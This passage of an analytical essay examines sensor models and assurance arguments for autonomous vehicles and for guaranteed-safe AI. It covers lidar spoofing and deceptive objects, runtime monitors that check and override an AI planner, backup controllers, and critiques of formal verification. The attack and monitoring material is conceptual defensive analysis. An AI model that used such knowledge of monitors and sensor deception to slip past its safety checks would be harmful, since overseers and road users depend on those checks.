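z = Hx + v + a,

where v is ordinary noise with a known distribution and a is whatever the attacker adds. The vector a has no distribution. It must be zero for sensors the attacker can't reach and at authenticated moments, and otherwise it can take any value. This is a set of sensor models like those that Cleaveland and colleagues used, except that the limits come from the attacker's abilities instead of confidence intervals.

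For example, suppose three sensors measure the distance to an obstacle, and the attacker controls at most one. The car uses the middle value. If the two uncompromised sensors read 19.9 m and 20.1 m, the middle value is between 19.9 m and 20.1 m whatever the third one reads. This bound doesn't depend on how likely an attack is. If the attacker controls two sensors, there is no bound. More generally, Jovanov and Pajic note that earlier resilient estimators need at least half of the sensors to be free of tampering.

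*Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) counts an attack as effective only if it makes the estimation error larger than a Kalman filter's would be with the same sensors and no attack. The designer therefore doesn't have to detect attacks that don't raise the error above that level.

The limits still need evidence. *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (2023) assumes at most one attack at a time, of a type the car doesn't know. It argues that a laser spoofer's hardware allows it to compromise only one lidar. But it also considers specially shaped objects that lidar software fails to detect, and one such object can deceive several lidars. A second lidar therefore protects against the laser but possibly not against the object. The hardware assumption may also become false as equipment improves, so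 it needs regular review.

Worst-case rules can make a system easier to disrupt. Suppose one of a car's two sensors reports an obstacle, the other reports a clear road, and an attacker may control either. The attacker could be faking an obstacle or hiding a real one, and the car can't tell which from the readings. The only safe rule is to brake whenever either sensor reports an obstacle. This prevents collisions with an obstacle hidden from one sensor, but it also lets anyone who can fool either sensor stop the car.

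## Arguing from a sensor model that an AI system is safe

A bound that holds no matter what an attacker does covers only one quantity, such as the distance to an obstacle. But a vehicle plans with a model of everything around it, so a safety argument has to cover that whole model and how the vehicle uses it. In 2020, Jha and colleagues outlined the most complete argument of this kind, which they called model-centered assurance.

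### Checking plans against the model

An autonomous system can be divided into perception, which builds the world model, and action, which uses the model to plan. Machine learning may do both jobs, but checking a plan is much easier than making one. A conventional program, called a monitor, can simulate the planned maneuver in the model, allow for anything other road users might do, and override the maneuver if it could cause a crash. Engineers know how to assure such a program, but its checks are reliable only if the model is accurate.

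The monitor could build its own simple model from its own sensors, which is enough for last-second braking but can also cause harm. If the car moves over to give a cyclist extra room, a lane-keeping monitor with no information about the cyclist might steer back toward her. Judging whole plans takes a detailed model. If conventional software could build one, the planner would use it too, and if only machine learning can, the monitor has the same weakness as the planner. Jha and colleagues therefore let the monitor and planner use the same sensors and much the same model, and concentrate on assuring that model.

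The model only has to be "safely approximate", meaning that any action that is safe in the model is also safe in reality. A model that puts an obstacle a meter too close meets this condition if the car only needs to brake. One that puts it 3 meters too far left may not, because it can show a gap where there is none. The model also has to use human categories, because nobody can check the rule "don't hit a pedestrian" against the internal variables of a neural network.

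### Responding to surprises

The world model predicts what each sensor should report next, and a large prediction error counts as a surprise. The system can then adjust its sensors, its model or its situation in the world:

- If one sensor or one kind of sensor disagrees, it ignores that sensor for a while and relies on the others.
- If fog hides the lane markings, it infers the lanes from radar tracks of neighboring cars.
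- If the sun dazzles the cameras, it changes lanes into the shade of a truck.
- If many sensors disagree with the model, it revises the model or rebuilds it from scratch.

A slower process with general knowledge chooses among these responses. Suppose a car on a freeway has been tracking a van, and the camera's detector suddenly reports a bicycle, because someone has painted one on the van's rear doors. Bicycles aren't allowed on this freeway, so the process keeps the label "van". It also adds low-probability objects, called "ghosts", to the model in places the sensors can't see, such as behind a truck. The car then avoids maneuvers that would be dangerous if a ghost were real.

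Jha and colleagues argue that this process only makes the model more cautious, so its mistakes can't make the model less safe. This is true of ghosts but not of the painted bicycle, because there the process removes a possibility. If a real cyclist strayed onto the freeway, the same rule could make the model classify her as a van and predict that she would keep moving at a van's speed. Uber's designers made a similar assumption when they didn't account for pedestrians away from crosswalks.

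### The claims that need evidence

Apart from the monitor, the safety argument depends on two claims: that small prediction errors mean the model is safely approximate, and that it remains so after a surprise. Jha and colleagues support the second claim by going through the possible causes of surprise. A fault-tolerant computer handles hardware faults. If the software briefly misreads a scene, the system holds the last good values for a few frames or trusts a different kind of sensor. If the error lasts or affects several sensors, the slower process repairs the model.

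Trusting a different kind of sensor assumes that the two kinds fail independently, which they call plausible. Fog, dirt and shared clocks make this doubtful at the failure rates they want, 10⁻⁹ and lower. In a 2022 talk, Jha and colleagues propose using the whole argument as the prior for conservative Bayesian inference, which shortens testing if assessors already have, say, 90% confidence in the system. The argument is a sensible source for that initial confidence, but assessors can't be more confident in its conclusion than in the weakest claim it needs.

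The claim about small errors is the harder one, because a system that can't detect red cars will correctly predict readings that omit them. Jha and colleagues call such faults systemic and rely on tests in simulated scenes to find them. They expect a few million simulated miles, some with rain and fog, to give reasonable assurance.

Simulated driving can support the safety argument if the simulator is good enough. Suppose a car meets 1,000 vehicles an hour, and one in 1,000 vehicles that it never detects leads to a crash. Three million simulated miles at 30 mph take 100,000 hours and include 10⁸ vehicles. If the software detects all of them, we can rule out a rate of undetected vehicles above about 3 × 10⁻⁸. That corresponds to at most 3 × 10⁻⁸ crashes an hour, which is within a budget of 10⁻⁷. But a simulator with a library of 500 vehicle models would show the software the same 500 vehicles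 200,000 times each. It would reveal that the software misses red cars, because someone thought of varying the color, but not that it misses a vehicle nobody put in the library.

### Traces of an undetected car

An undetected red car can still leave indirect evidence, because it hides what is behind it. In their 2022 talk, Jha and colleagues suggest that if a tracked car disappears, the system should infer an undetected object in front of it. Suppose a red car pulls in front of a van that the detector normally finds in 95% of frames. If misses were independent, the probability of missing the van in ten frames in a row would be about 10⁻¹³, so the system would have to look for another explanation. A red car parked on an empty road hides no tracked vehicle, and only a missing stretch of lane marking might reveal it.

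Radar would detect the car whatever its color, but under the rule for a single disagreeing sensor, the system would ignore the radar at first. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), which adopts the approach as one way to argue that perception is accurate, suggests a better rule. The system may treat an unexpected result from a learned component as a sensor error, but may change the model if the result comes from a conventional sensor with a long operating record. Under this rule, the red car would enter the model as soon as the radar detected it, but so would ghost echoes from guardrails.

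*A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture* (2022) adds that ambiguous or novel inputs should also start the slower process, not just surprising ones. This could help with the red cars if they look unlike anything in the training data.

### Predicting pixels or predicting objects

Whether an undetected car causes a prediction error depends mostly on what the system predicts. If it predicted lidar points, the red car would cause an error by returning echoes from places where the model contains only empty road. Jha and colleagues prefer to predict lists of detected objects. Their 2022 slides call pixels and point clouds "too low" a level, on the grounds that details such as color are irrelevant. This reason fits poorly with their hardest case, a system that fails on one color.

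There are good practical reasons to model a list of detected objects instead of raw pixels. A likelihood for raw pixels can penalize a tiny error in brightness more than a missing pedestrian, whereas a list of objects contains no brightness values. The drawback is that the "sensor" now consists of a camera and a learned detector. Its p(z|x) is a table of detection and confusion rates, as for any classifier treated as a sensor. Developers can't derive these rates from optics, so they have to estimate them from sampled scenes. The estimates hold only for the kinds of scenes in the sample, and developers have to measure the rates again whenever they retrain the network.

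According to the slides, producing a list of objects may require some reasoning backward from effects to causes. This weakens the original case against classifiers, which was that they reason in this way. Predictions then help check whether the detector's results are consistent over time, but they don't replace the detector.

Physics can support more of the sensor model at the level of lidar points, because the speed of light and the geometry of the beam determine where an echo should come from. But the world model must then also represent surfaces, rain and other things that a planner doesn't otherwise need. A system could plan with objects and still check the lidar points, treating any cluster of points that no object in the world model explains as an obstacle of unknown type. The red car would then be included without being classified, but a dark, wet car that returns no echo would still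 be missing.

### What the later experiments tested

In *Runtime Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks Using Top-Down Context Models* (2022), Roy, Cobb, Jha and colleagues tested a two-layer monitor inspired by the 2020 paper. The lower layer measures how far a network's internal features, and their influence on its decision, are from what is typical for the chosen class. The upper layer estimates how probable each object's label is, given the other objects in the image.

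The test of the upper layer used 106,060 images made to show objects in unusual surroundings, such as an out-of-place elephant. Each method's score is the probability that it ranks an out-of-context case above a normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The upper layer scored 0.980, a version without the neighboring objects' labels and positions scored 0.589, and the network's own confidence scored 0.043. The confidence ranked the cases almost exactly backward, so reversing it would give 0.957. The advantage of modeling the context may therefore be much smaller than it looks.

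The lower layer was about as good as existing methods. In one test, it rejected 84% of unfamiliar images while accepting 95% of familiar ones, compared with 73% for an earlier method. In another, the earlier method did better, 97% to 94%. All the tests used still images and treated the two layers separately, so they didn't test the central idea of predicting the next reading and correcting the model. The upper layer evaluates only objects that the detector has found, so it can't reveal a red car that the detector missed.

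*Semantic Verification of Foundation Models* (Jha, 2025) reports results for TrinityAI, a system that the research institute SRI International developed from 2017 to 2024 on similar principles. The table compares the accuracy of its classifier, which uses context, with that of a standard image network when objects were fully visible and when half of each object was hidden.

| Objects | Share of data | Standard network, visible | Standard network, half hidden | TrinityAI, visible | TrinityAI, half hidden |
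|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 89% | 79% | 96% | 93% |
| People | 19% | 92% | 95% | 98% | 98% |
| Cars | 44% | 93% | 87% | 97% | 94% |
| Motorcycles | 1% | 61% | 12% | 73% | 65% |
| Bicycles | 1% | 57% | 2% | 66% | 31% |

Context clearly helps, but the system still misclassifies more than two thirds of half-hidden bicycles. These bicycles hardly affect the overall accuracy of 93% because they make up only 1% of the data. A sensor model for a car needs the separate figure for bicycles. Jha also lists quantitative, spatial and temporal reasoning among the failure cases, and the slower process needs all three to judge whether an object is moving like a bicycle or a van.

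Rushby, a coauthor of the 2020 paper, now treats assured perception as a longer-term goal. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) still recommend the architecture, but hold that nobody can guarantee the accuracy of models built by learned perception. For the near term, they favor simple guards, each for a narrow situation, such as automatic emergency braking with radar for forward collisions on highways below 80 mph. They would add a learned safety layer between the planner and the guard. If the planner mistakes an obstacle for a cardboard box and plans to drive over it, this layer can change lanes early so that the guard doesn't have to brake hard. The layer needs no assurance, because it is meant to reduce how often the car depends on the guard.

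### Can a world model be good enough?

The dispute over guaranteed-safe AI concerns the same problem on a larger scale, because supporters of the approach want to prove the safety of AI systems much more capable than a self-driving car.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by noting that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This is their strongest argument. The lidar's noise, the share of dark, wet cars and the rule about bicycles on freeways are separate assumptions that different people can check, whereas a test score for a whole system combines them. They also argue that if AI systems can plan reliably enough to be dangerous, accurate enough world models must be possible. But that shows only that some model can predict well, and that model might be inside the AI system and impossible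 for humans to audit.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply from supporters of the approach, argues that a model can be vague and still be sound. For instance, one could guarantee that a virus can't infect people without simulating a human body, by showing that none of the virus's proteins can get it through the membrane of a human cell. Such a cautious test would also rule out some useful gene therapies.

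The reply also describes a way to reduce what a proof must cover. An advanced controller runs the system, and a simple backup can take over at any time. The verifier only has to show that the backup could still bring the system to safety after the next couple of steps. A car at 20 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 40 m to stop, and it travels 4 m in two steps of 0.1 seconds, so the sensor model would have to support a claim about the next 44 m of road rather than the whole trip. The car must still detect whatever is in those 44 m.

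Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that anyone could obtain models and data about initial conditions good enough to support strong guarantees about the physical world. His example is the Perseverance Mars lander, for which the guarantee covered the software's internal behavior but not the landing. A sensor model has the same gap, because calibrating a lidar can't establish what is standing on the road.

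In an online discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, one critic called building a sufficiently predictive, interpretable model "very likely to be totally unworkable even with vast amounts of AI labor". The critic argued that caution doesn't help much, because a cautious verifier must reject all code if the model can't distinguish safe code from code that exploits an unknown security flaw. The critic added that making this distinction may take nearly as much intelligence as the AI system has.

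A defender replied that the model only has to predict what matters for the specification. Learning the rules of chess is much easier than learning to play well, so one could prove, without a model of good play, that a chess program can't lose within a given number of moves. The example is fair, but it leaves out perception, because a chess program receives the exact position. A robot that watched the board through a camera would need a sensor model for the pieces.

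Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, likes formal verification but says that many papers "substantially over-claim". A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* went further, calling it "risible" to claim that useful, sound approximations are feasible. That is too strong as a general statement, though the counterexamples are narrow. Satellite navigation has used such bounds for aircraft for over 20 years, and Cleaveland and colleagues computed useful ones for a simulated braking car.

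Monitoring a system in operation is useful even if it has a guarantee, though the same commenter said it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. The guarantee depends on the model's assumptions, and monitoring can reveal when one of them fails, as WAAS's storm detector did in January 2026.

### Funding and recent work

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Dalrymple's affiliation on the 2024 paper, has a £59 million program for this approach called Safeguarded AI. Publications from 2026 make more modest claims for world models than the guaranteed-safe AI proposals do.

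*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) separates the model from the filter that enforces safety limits. The model outputs the likely consequences of an action, its uncertainty and any unconfirmed assumptions. The filter then accepts, changes or rejects the action. The system also checks whether its observations are recent, whether the model applies to the current situation and whether a backup action is available. According to the paper, better calibration can't reveal a hazard that the model can't represent, such as an undetectable red car.

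The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that planning can favor actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose a planner compares 20 equally dangerous plans, and the model has a 10% chance of overlooking the danger in each. If these errors are independent, the model overlooks the danger in at least one plan 88% of the time, and the planner will pick such a plan because it looks safest. A sensor model's errors in a few rare states can therefore do more harm than its average error suggests, because the planner may steer the system into those states.

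### From instrumented plants to human affairs

How much a sensor model can support a safety argument depends on the setting. As in the example of the dark, wet cars, p(z|x) combines how the instrument behaves under each condition with how often each condition occurs. The table grades some settings by the evidence available for each of these two parts.

| Setting | What the instrument does under known conditions | How often each condition occurs |
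|---|---|---|
| Software that checks digital data | The program reads the data directly | Few hidden conditions |
| Instrumented plant or power grid | Calibration against references | Mostly known from the design, and open to inspection |
| Aircraft on a satellite approach | Certified error bounds | Decades of monitoring, but no stable rate for interference |
| Vehicle on a closed site | Calibration and track tests | The owner can survey the site and control who enters |
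| Vehicle on the open road | Calibration and track tests | Surveys that are incomplete and go out of date |
| Human affairs | No calibration possible | No stable frequencies |

Suppose a tank in a chemical plant must stay below 50 °C, and the controller switches off the heater at 48 °C. If calibration error, drift and delay together never exceed 2 °C, the temperature at the thermometer stays within the limit. Engineers can check this by hanging a reference thermometer beside it. Other parts of the tank could be hotter, but the tank doesn't change from day to day, so engineers can look for hot spots.

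*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* names electrical grids, supply chains, and research and development as good uses for the approach because they are scientifically well understood. But the quality of their readings differs. A grid operator reads voltages from calibrated instruments, while the stock figures in a supply chain depend partly on what people type in.

On the open road, developers can vouch for the sensor but not for everything it will encounter. Restricting the system to one situation, as Bloomfield and Rushby propose for their guards, leaves fewer conditions to survey and so makes its surroundings more like a closed site. Developers still can't control hazards such as debris falling from a truck.

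When an AI system deals with people, the state is often what someone intends, and the sensor readings are what they say or write. A system that handles payments might receive the message "the new account details are correct" from a supplier or from a fraudster. Laboratory tests can't measure how often people with a given intention write a given message, and the frequencies change once people learn how the system responds. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by supporters, concedes that the approach is poorly suited to chatbots and to problems that depend on individual people. A commenter on the reply asked how anyone would construct a sound approximation of human psychology.

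Dalrymple and colleagues would let the model include every way a person might behave. A verifier could then prove very little about whether a message is true. It could still prove that the system pays only accounts on a signed list, because this property doesn't depend on what any message means.
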